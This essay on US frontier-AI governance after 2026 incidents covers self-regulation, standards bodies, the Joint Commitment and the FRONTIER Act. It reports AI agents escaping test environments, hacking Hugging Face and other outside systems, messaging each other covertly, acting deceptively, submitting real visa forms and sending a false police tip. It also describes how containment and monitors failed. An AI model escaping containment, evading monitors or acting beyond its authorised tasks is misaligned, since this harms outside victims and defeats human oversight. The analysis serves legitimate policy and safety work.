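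The argument does not explain everything. OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems too, so the company had a strong selfish reason to stop them. Anthropic and Irregular did not know that the test machines were connected to the internet. Part of the problem is technical. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment, and researchers doubt that better security controls alone will be enough.

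But ignorance can itself result from weak incentives. Once Anthropic decided to look, it found three incidents within a day, including some three months old. It acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand, or watching the test logs as they came in, could have revealed the problem sooner. The companies also had better tools than they were using. OpenAI found, according to its technical report, that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked its three main incidents. The companies had switched off such safeguards for the tests, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have spoiled the results.

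### Reputation, customers and the courts

Defenders of self-regulation reply that companies are hurt by their mistakes, because bad publicity drives customers away and victims can sue. In the example above, lost customers and lawsuits would each raise the share of the damage the company expects to bear.

Some evidence supports the first part. Patrick Moorhead, a business technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and would cost their developers business. He said security was "moving up" among companies' criteria for choosing a technology supplier. Fortune (2026) reported in July that other AI executives had pressed OpenAI to explain the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it in August.

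Concern for its reputation restrains a company only if customers hear about its failures. Google had known about its incidents for about seven weeks before a newspaper revealed them. Two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without harming its reputation. Customers also need a better developer to switch to. Four of the largest American developers have had similar failures within months of each other, so a bank that is unhappy with one of them gains little by switching to another.

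**California's lawsuit** against OpenAI will test whether the courts can do more. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). He accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which legally means conduct that unreasonably harms the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

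California argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) reported that Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and rejected the idea that a company could blame its machines. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

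OpenAI's timeline may help the state, because the July 4 outage showed that agents were doing things nobody intended. OpenAI could answer that it fixed the flaw within days and reported it to the software's maker. It could also say that no one had seen an attack like this before. Delangue has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a company can be liable for carelessness even if it meant no harm.

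AI companies will have a financial reason to monitor their tests well if California wins, even for models they never sell. If the state loses because the attack was too novel to foresee, OpenAI's rivals will find that defence much harder to use after the summer of 2026. The case began four months after the attack and could take years.

Victims also need to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and a company that never notices a break-in will not sue. A very large attack could cause more damage than the developer can pay for, so victims would bear some of the losses even if the courts worked perfectly.

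State governments have other ways to apply pressure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that asked OpenAI for answers. California also had a binding agreement with OpenAI from 2025, when Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring. The agreement includes security commitments, such as an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model, according to POLITICO reporting summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI had this committee in July, but it did not prevent the attack.

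### When companies held back

Companies have also given up sales or accepted embarrassment when no law required them to. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

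This is some of the best evidence for self-regulation. A company's own test stopped a release, which no government test is publicly known to have done. The faults that OpenAI's staff found were similar to those behind the July attack, which suggests that the company had learned from it. Holding the model back did OpenAI limited harm, however, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders cannot tell how bad a result has to be before OpenAI holds a model back, or whether it would do the same if a rival were about to overtake it.

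In April, Anthropic decided to give Mythos only to selected organisations, as O'Brien (2026) described in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*. This meant turning away paying customers, but it also brought the company publicity and closer relations with some of the world's largest businesses.

Anthropic's disclosures in July and September are harder to explain by self-interest. It told two organisations about break-ins they had missed, disclosed an incident that nobody outside the company was asking about, and withdrew an explanation that had made its models look better. OpenAI also went beyond the minimum by letting outsiders read its agents' reasoning, though only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Google's silence shows the limit of voluntary disclosure, since each company decides for itself what the public needs to know.

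### Do companies keep their pledges?

Individual cases can mislead, so researchers have also tried to measure whether companies do what they promise. The most thorough attempt covers eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. The commitments included testing models for dangers such as hacking, sharing information about risks, protecting the models' parameters from theft, and reporting publicly on what models can do. In 2024, people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the commitments a good first step, faster and more flexible than legislation.

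In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the pledges to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched each company's published documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point each time they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

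| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest score (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest score (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model parameters | 17% |
| Companies scoring zero for protecting model parameters | 11 of 16 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. They were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher than those that signed later.

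The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies may have good reasons not to describe how they protect their models from theft. Some of the zeros for security may therefore reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Some signatories mostly do not build models, so a promise to guard parameters hardly applied to them. Apple had signed only five months before the study's cut-off date. Yes-or-no scoring also gives a token effort the same score as a thorough one. The researchers also could not tell whether the pledge had changed companies' behaviour.

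The scores are also weak evidence of how a company will handle a new kind of danger. OpenAI ranked first in 2024, but in 2026 its agents carried out the most extensive of the known attacks. The 30 questions cover outside testing and the theft of parameters, but not whether a company keeps its own agents from getting out, so a high score does not prove that a company's research systems are safe.

Wang and colleagues blame much of the problem on how the White House designed the commitments. The wording was vague, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies complied. They recommend that each company make precise promises suited to its work and publish evidence that it has kept them, such as a report six months after signing. The independent audits in the Joint Commitment could supply some of that evidence, but the pledge is too new to have a comparable score.

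### What a government test would have caught

A government test just before release would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The model that carried out most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no release date to trigger the government's review under Executive Order 14409.

CAISI did test GPT-5.6, the other model involved. The administration had cleared it by July 8, the day agents inside OpenAI found their new way to communicate. CAISI has not published its results, so outsiders do not know whether its testers saw any sign of this behaviour. Even if they had seen it, stopping the public launch would not have stopped OpenAI from using the model internally.

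The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google happened during cybersecurity tests. More such tests, with equally weak containment, would have created more opportunities for a break-in. Government testers can make similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes UK AISI's July incident with Mythos 5 alongside the company's own.

A better-designed test might have caught the models' recklessness. Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. When the company later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so a tester who ran the exercise three times would have had a 99% chance of seeing the problem at least once. For Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%, and three runs would have about a two-in-three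 chance of revealing the problem.

Anthropic knew what to look for by then, so these figures make the task seem easier than it was beforehand. But a government agency that had learned about Google's incidents in May could have written a similar exercise and tested every company's models with it. The companies would first have had to notice the incidents and report them at the time.

Inspecting the test environments would have helped more directly. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had trouble with tests from the same contractor, and checking once whether its machines could reach the internet might have prevented most of the known incidents outside OpenAI. The October federal guidance recommends such controls, but an agency that sees a model only in the last 30 days before release would not be there to check them.

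## Who should write the security standards?

A security standard for frontier models must specify how hard it should be to bypass a model's filters, how to isolate a test environment, and how good at hacking a model must be before its developer treats it differently. AI companies, NIST and the NSA all worked on parts of this in 2026, but the law doesn't require developers to follow most of the results.

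Researchers have not agreed on how to measure much of what the standards would cover. Khan (2026) found in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a framework OpenAI proposed to Congress in June relied on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Even hacking ability has no agreed test. The framework also uses the term "severe risk" in its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability without defining it. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared this with the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

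There are four main candidates for the job:

| Who drafts | Best argument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies and their consortia | They see new dangers first and can change a rule in weeks | They decide how strict their own rules will be |
| NIST, with CAISI | Anyone can comment on a draft and read the result | The process is slow, and CAISI needs the companies' help |
| The NSA | It knows how skilled attackers work and can use secret information | Outsiders cannot check its decisions |
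| Industry, with a public regulator's approval | The drafters know the technology and cannot approve their own work | A standard can take years |

### Companies and their consortia

Ilona Cohen is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a company that helps organisations find and fix security flaws. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity*, Cohen said that regulations can take years to develop and that technology may make them irrelevant in the meantime. Companies often know about attacks and vulnerabilities earlier and in more detail than the government does.

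Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale makes good use of the companies' knowledge, since they see many attempts to get past their filters. But all four have a financial interest in how it works, because a low score would help a company argue that it should not have to withdraw a product.

Khan found a similar problem in OpenAI's framework. Each developer would write its own safety rules, report on how it had followed them, and decide what to remove from the public version. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its own rules, so a company with weak rules could pass easily.

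A consortium's rules also apply only to its members. Cohen worked in the Obama White House at the time of a breach involving more than 20 million government personnel records, and concluded that an organisation is only as secure as the weakest part of its systems. That lesson is a reason to hold every company to the same minimum standards, although Cohen thinks regulation is slow. OpenAI now takes a similar view. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

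### NIST and CAISI

NIST usually works in public, which gives small companies, universities and critics a chance to object before a standard is final, but also takes time. NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on May 14, 2026, and announced the report on it on November 2, 172 days later. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. NIST had still not updated its guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, which the report lists as future work.

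CAISI's main weakness is its dependence on the companies. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would develop its test methods together with the developers it evaluates. Khan points out that the government already has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers. It lacks access to the models, the newest methods and enough people who understand them. It could acquire these and write the tests alone, but writing them with the companies is quicker.

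The companies could gradually shape the tests to suit themselves. Khan warns that an agency that can revise its standards at will is always exposed to pressure from whoever understands the technology best. US law generally requires an agency to publish a draft of a binding rule, take comments and give reasons for its decisions. OpenAI's framework does not mention this process. Following it would slow CAISI down but would also let outsiders see when a company had persuaded the agency to weaken a test.

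Some members of Congress want federal agencies to do more of this work. In October, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to set new safety standards and test models more rigorously for security threats, including their ability to escape test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

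### The NSA and its classified threshold

The NSA spies on foreign computer systems and protects American military ones, so its staff know a lot about how skilled attackers work. To use that knowledge, Executive Order 14409 has the NSA's director decide which models are covered frontier models.

Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that this gives one official too much power. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu argues that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The classified test might, for example, overrate models that are good at short puzzles but poor at attacking whole networks. The official who approved the threshold would then have to notice the mistake, because the companies might never see enough of the test to point it out.

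The order's wording mostly supports Liu's reading. According to the Federal Register text, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the test together, and the NSA's director then makes "such a determination". The phrase follows a passage about setting the threshold, but it seems to cover decisions on individual models too. The director must consult several other officials, who may well question a decision, but they all work for the same administration, and the order does not require any of them to repeat the test.

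Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as well as a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. The Software Engineering Institute also helps run the reporting platform behind Gold Eagle. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

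An extra assessment would take time and money, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. The proposal protects the process better against developers than against the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The department would choose the assessors and already pays the centres for other work, so a centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that one of its agencies had made a mistake.

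Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a group of rural hospitals could tell whether it was likely to qualify. Such criteria might also have prevented some of the distrust that arose before June's export-control order, when officials learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than they had approved.

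Liu would keep the test itself classified because developers could tune a model to stay just under a published threshold. The threshold could also reveal what the government knows, even if the test questions stayed secret. For example, if officials announced that a model counts as dangerous once it can get past a particular type of firewall, foreign spies might infer that the NSA considers that firewall a serious obstacle and weaker ones easy to beat.

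These reasons do not justify keeping everything secret. Without revealing the tests themselves, the NSA could publish the broad kinds of attack it tests, how often it revises the threshold, and how many models it has assessed.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to assess a security agency's judgement. In June, officials from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models would transform hacking within months. CyberScoop noted that their statement did not specifically cite classified sources. Much of the reasoning matched what independent experts had been saying for months, so readers had other grounds to believe it. Outsiders have no comparable way to check an agency's decision that a model falls just below a classified threshold.

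The NSA's spying also gives it a conflict of interest, because unfixed flaws can help it break into foreign systems. In 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had built a weakness into a random-number generator that NIST had approved as a standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. The episode also damaged trust in NIST, so a civilian body needs some independence from the security agency that advises it.

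### The October 2026 guidance

In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly wrote a standard of ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

The practices cover incidents from preparation to public disclosure. Before a test, NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to look for ways an agent could copy its own parameters, run without monitoring or communicate through unauthorised channels. OpenAI's agents had left each other messages for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, so this advice addresses a known failure. The agencies also want developers to hold drills, check that their monitors work, and let independent auditors examine their controls.

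If an agent breaks the rules, the developer should stop it, preserve the evidence and work out what it did. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance also recommends keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, investigating the root cause, and strengthening controls before the system runs again. The agencies want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project. The developer should then tell the people affected, the government and the public.

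The agencies also want reports of near-misses, events that could easily have become control incidents. Reports of many near-misses can show which controls keep failing, while an accident may reveal only one weakness.

An incident can be serious enough to report even if no one hacks anything. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems, but the model had left the practice environment without being told to.

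The guidance leaves several important matters open:

- **Severity.** Each developer should set its own criteria for how serious an incident is. The agencies list severity scores as future work, but also say that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Two companies could therefore rate the same break-in differently and respond in different ways.
- **What counts as an incident.** The guidance covers uninstructed actions that affect nobody outside the company. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A developer that relied on the press release might overlook an agent that broke its limits but stayed inside the company's systems.
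- **How to tell the government.** The White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting them. The voluntary practices came out the next day, so two groups of officials were working on reporting at the same time.
- **Legal risk.** A frank report might say when a company noticed a problem, which safeguards failed and what its engineers knew. That would help other developers prevent a repeat, but Hoefer points out that it could also help someone suing the company. California's lawsuit over the July attack makes this more than a theoretical worry.

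Developers also need to know how quickly they should look for incidents. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that started when Anthropic noticed the problem would not have shortened the two months before that.

### Should standards follow practice?

Tews thinks official standards should follow what works in industry. This makes sense when companies have tried several methods and can compare the results, but a common practice may be a bad one. In October, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because people could not read all the data. An official standard that copied industry in June would probably have allowed this. The October guidance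 recommends that both people and AI systems test the controls, and Johnson reads it as a warning against relying on AI alone.

Governments had also identified some of the dangers before the July attack. On May 1, CISA (2026) and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries published advice on adopting AI agents. According to TechTarget, it listed behavioural misalignment, unclear records of what an agent did, and "privilege creep", in which an agent gradually gains more access than it needs. The advice was mainly for organisations that use agents, not for developers testing them, and it did not prevent the attack.

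The best counterexample to Tews's claim comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so a software maker cannot fix them by correcting a few lines of code. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

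A replacement already existed. In 2016, NIST had started a public competition to find methods that could resist quantum computers, which could break much of the cryptography now in use. Researchers from around the world submitted designs and spent years trying to break one another's. NIST published the first three resulting standards in August 2024. These "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics, and the newly discovered weaknesses do not affect them.

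So the standard came more than two years before the discovery, and industry then had to catch up. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026) recounts that on December 2 the NSA urged organisations that run national security systems to switch faster, and mentioned that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in use. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's advice the same day in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several more years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

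Industry still deserves credit for finding the weaknesses and reporting them promptly. NIST was also partly lucky, because the standards it had prepared for quantum computers happened to resist this danger too. Researchers had known about the quantum threat since 1994, and they could attack a proposed cipher for years before anyone had to use it. They cannot spend years testing controls on an AI model that nobody has built yet. Tews's advice therefore makes more sense for the details of containing AI agents than for cryptography.

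Waiting for practice to develop is risky when the danger is predictable. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA warned that foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. A power company that waits for everyone else to adopt the new standards could buy such equipment and have to replace it early. Otto (2026) describes readiness in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* as the ability to change algorithms quickly, since even the new ones may one day fail.

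The cryptography case also shows that a public standard can protect people from a danger whose details are secret. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish their methods, and they consulted the government about what to disclose and when. But anyone can read and adopt NIST's replacement standards without knowing how the old cryptography fails.

Publishing a standard early does not mean people will adopt it on time. More than three-quarters of federal civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). CISA directives are supposed to be compulsory, but the Homeland Security inspector general found that CISA lacked the power to enforce them.

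### What the electricity grid can teach

US electricity regulation offers a way to combine industry's knowledge with government oversight. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people, Congress passed a law in 2005 that made reliability standards for the high-voltage grid compulsory. A private non-profit body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts the standards, including those on cybersecurity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a draft, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject. Utilities can face penalties for breaking an approved standard.

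Engineers who run the grid help write the rules, so they can warn FERC if a security measure might itself cause a blackout. The speed of the process varies a great deal:

| Step | Physical security of substations | Monitoring inside computer networks |
|---|---|---|
| FERC orders a standard | March 2014 | January 2023 |
| NERC submits a draft | May 2014 | June 2024 |
| FERC approves it | November 2014 | June 2025 |
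| First compliance date | October 2015 | October 2028 |
| Total time | Almost 19 months | About 5 years and 8 months |

FERC ordered the substation standard after an armed attack on a California substation in April 2013. It gave NERC 90 days to write a draft, and NERC took 77. Because of the tight deadline, the standard had few technical details. It required owners to identify their most important sites, write a security plan and get an independent review, but largely let them choose the protections.

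The monitoring standard is closer to what AI companies need, because it requires utilities to watch for suspicious activity inside their own networks. More than half of the standard's timeline is for installation, which AI companies could probably do faster on machines they control. But drafting and approval alone took 29 months. In about a year, AI models went from failing all of UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles to solving most of them, so a standard that took as long to write and approve could be badly out of date when it took effect.

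The small number of frontier developers would also be a problem. NERC's drafts have usually needed a two-thirds majority in a weighted vote of groups that include utilities and large electricity customers. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. With the same threshold, if each had one vote and nobody else voted, any two could block a draft because the other three would have only 60% of the vote. Hospitals, software maintainers and independent security researchers would also need votes, or the companies that object most to a rule could stop it.

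FERC also cannot rewrite a weak draft. It has to send the draft back with instructions and wait, so an AI regulator with the same powers would depend on the companies for every standard. Congress could let the regulator issue a temporary rule when the companies miss a deadline.

Since 2015, the energy secretary has had a separate emergency power to order protective measures for the grid, for up to 15 days at a time, after the president declares a grid security emergency. A similar power over AI models would have let officials act just as quickly against Fable 5 in June, but they would have had to renew the order after 15 days. The Commerce Department's letter had no published end date, and the last of its controls stayed in place for 18 days.

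## Who should enforce the standards?

A security standard protects people only if somebody checks whether developers follow it and can act when they don't. In the United States, AI companies still mostly do this themselves. Six of them promised in September 2026 to hire outside auditors. A bill in Congress would go further by having licensed private assessors examine the largest developers and report dangers to the Commerce Department. California and the European Union already have laws that let officials seek fines from AI developers.

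### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, in which each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

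1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether the controls work.
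4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

The wording about unintended access follows the summer's break-ins, which involved models from four of the six signatories. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that turning the promises into law might later make sense.

For now, the commitment creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Its supporters disagree about how much it settles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day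 of accelerating ambition*).

The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

- **By December 31, 2026,** each company will form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
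- **By January 31, 2027,** it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies must have standards for them to check. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every date on the list before anyone outside it had tested any of its controls.

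The board committee may be the weakest of the four layers at companies with a powerful founder. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace directors who disagree with him. Executives can also ignore an internal team that does its job. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly could help if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

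The main advantage of a pledge is speed. The companies signed this one ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, calls the pledge "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, is more doubtful. It argues that the commitment will work only with binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

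The record of earlier pledges supports the Atlantic Council's position. Based on public documents, researchers estimated that companies had done about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Nobody was responsible for checking. The new pledge improves on this by including an auditor, but the company hires the auditor, and the published terms do not require the company to release the results.

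A public promise can still have legal consequences. If a company advertised its independent audits and then hid a bad result, it might face a deception claim like the one in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, though a court would have to find that the advertising misled people.

### Who counts as independent?

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the commitment does not define who is qualified to audit an AI company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the commitment with audits of very different quality.

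For example, an AI company might hire an auditor that helped design the controls being audited. Or it might ask an auditor to examine only the filters on its public products. The auditor could honestly report that the filters worked well without looking at the research systems, where OpenAI's agents began their attack. Customers who saw only the word "audited" could easily think the result covered the whole company.

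Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties before they start, explain their methods and submit to outside quality checks. A team would also need expertise in both how models behave and how to audit a company's management, because people who have one may lack the other.

Schellman's objection is sound because the commitment leaves these terms undefined, but Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from rules that favoured accredited firms. Those rules could also exclude groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment and have more experience with misbehaving models than most accounting or security firms. An accreditation system should therefore test both whether an assessor understands AI agents and whether it follows normal auditing practice.

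### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors took the bill from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

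The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department and divides developers into three tiers. Companies in a higher tier also have all the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
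| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess its safety continuously |

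The yearly audit is meant to check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, which is the weakness Khan found in OpenAI's proposal. In the continuous assessment, an independent verification organisation (a private body with a government licence) judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill gives no method for weighing a benefit such as faster drug research against a small chance of a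 disastrous attack, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The assessor gets access to the company's staff, systems and uncensored records. It must report at least every six months to the company and the government at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes before officials see the report. If a model gains new abilities and an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the assessor has seven days to say so. This rule addresses a problem government testers have already had with models that improve after testing.

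Unlike the review in Executive Order 14409, these assessments also cover models that a company uses only internally. An assessor could therefore have examined how OpenAI contained the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The bill might also have required Google to tell officials about its model's break-ins weeks before a newspaper revealed them. "Loss of control" of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report within three days. But the bill does not define loss of control, so Google could have argued that its model stopped once it detected that the target was real. The report would also have been confidential, and Congress would get only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting by January 2028.

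### An emergency, step by step

If an assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

Suppose the bill has become law and a very large developer is using a new model inside the company. On March 1, its assessor concludes that the model can escape its test environment and shut down parts of the electricity grid, and that the company's controls would not stop it. If everyone took the full time allowed, the case might go like this:

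| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 4 | The assessor refers the case to the Secretary. |
| March 6 | After hearing from the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem, the Secretary issues a provisional order to stop using the model. |
| March 16 | The developer asks for a hearing on the last day it can do so. |
| April 15 | The Secretary's 30 days to hold the hearing and decide run out. The Secretary upholds the order. |
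| April 18 | The Secretary issues a final order with written findings. The developer can now challenge it in court. |
| April 20 | The provisional order would have lapsed if there had been no final order. |
| July 17 | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it. |

The Secretary could act faster, issuing the first order without a warning if the danger left no time for one. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Disobeying it could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

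The developer would have several protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate. The developer could also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and would get an answer within 14 days.

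Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, which takes 43 days in the example. If the Secretary instead let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get an ordinary court review. By comparison, the June export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. The Secretary could not impose a second provisional order without materially different facts, but a 45-day ban could still ruin a product launch. Before a final order, the developer's main defence would be a hearing run by the Secretary or someone the Secretary appoints.

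A provisional order could be most effective before a model leaves the company. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted with them, but would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Would the bill have prevented the June order?

Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order. They could not use another law for that purpose unless it expressly mentioned this part of the act. If the Commerce Department sent a company a letter like the one Anthropic received over Fable 5, the company could ask a court to declare the letter unenforceable.

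Officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, for example that a foreign company could copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. The department would then say it was protecting American technology, not preventing an imminent catastrophe. A court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

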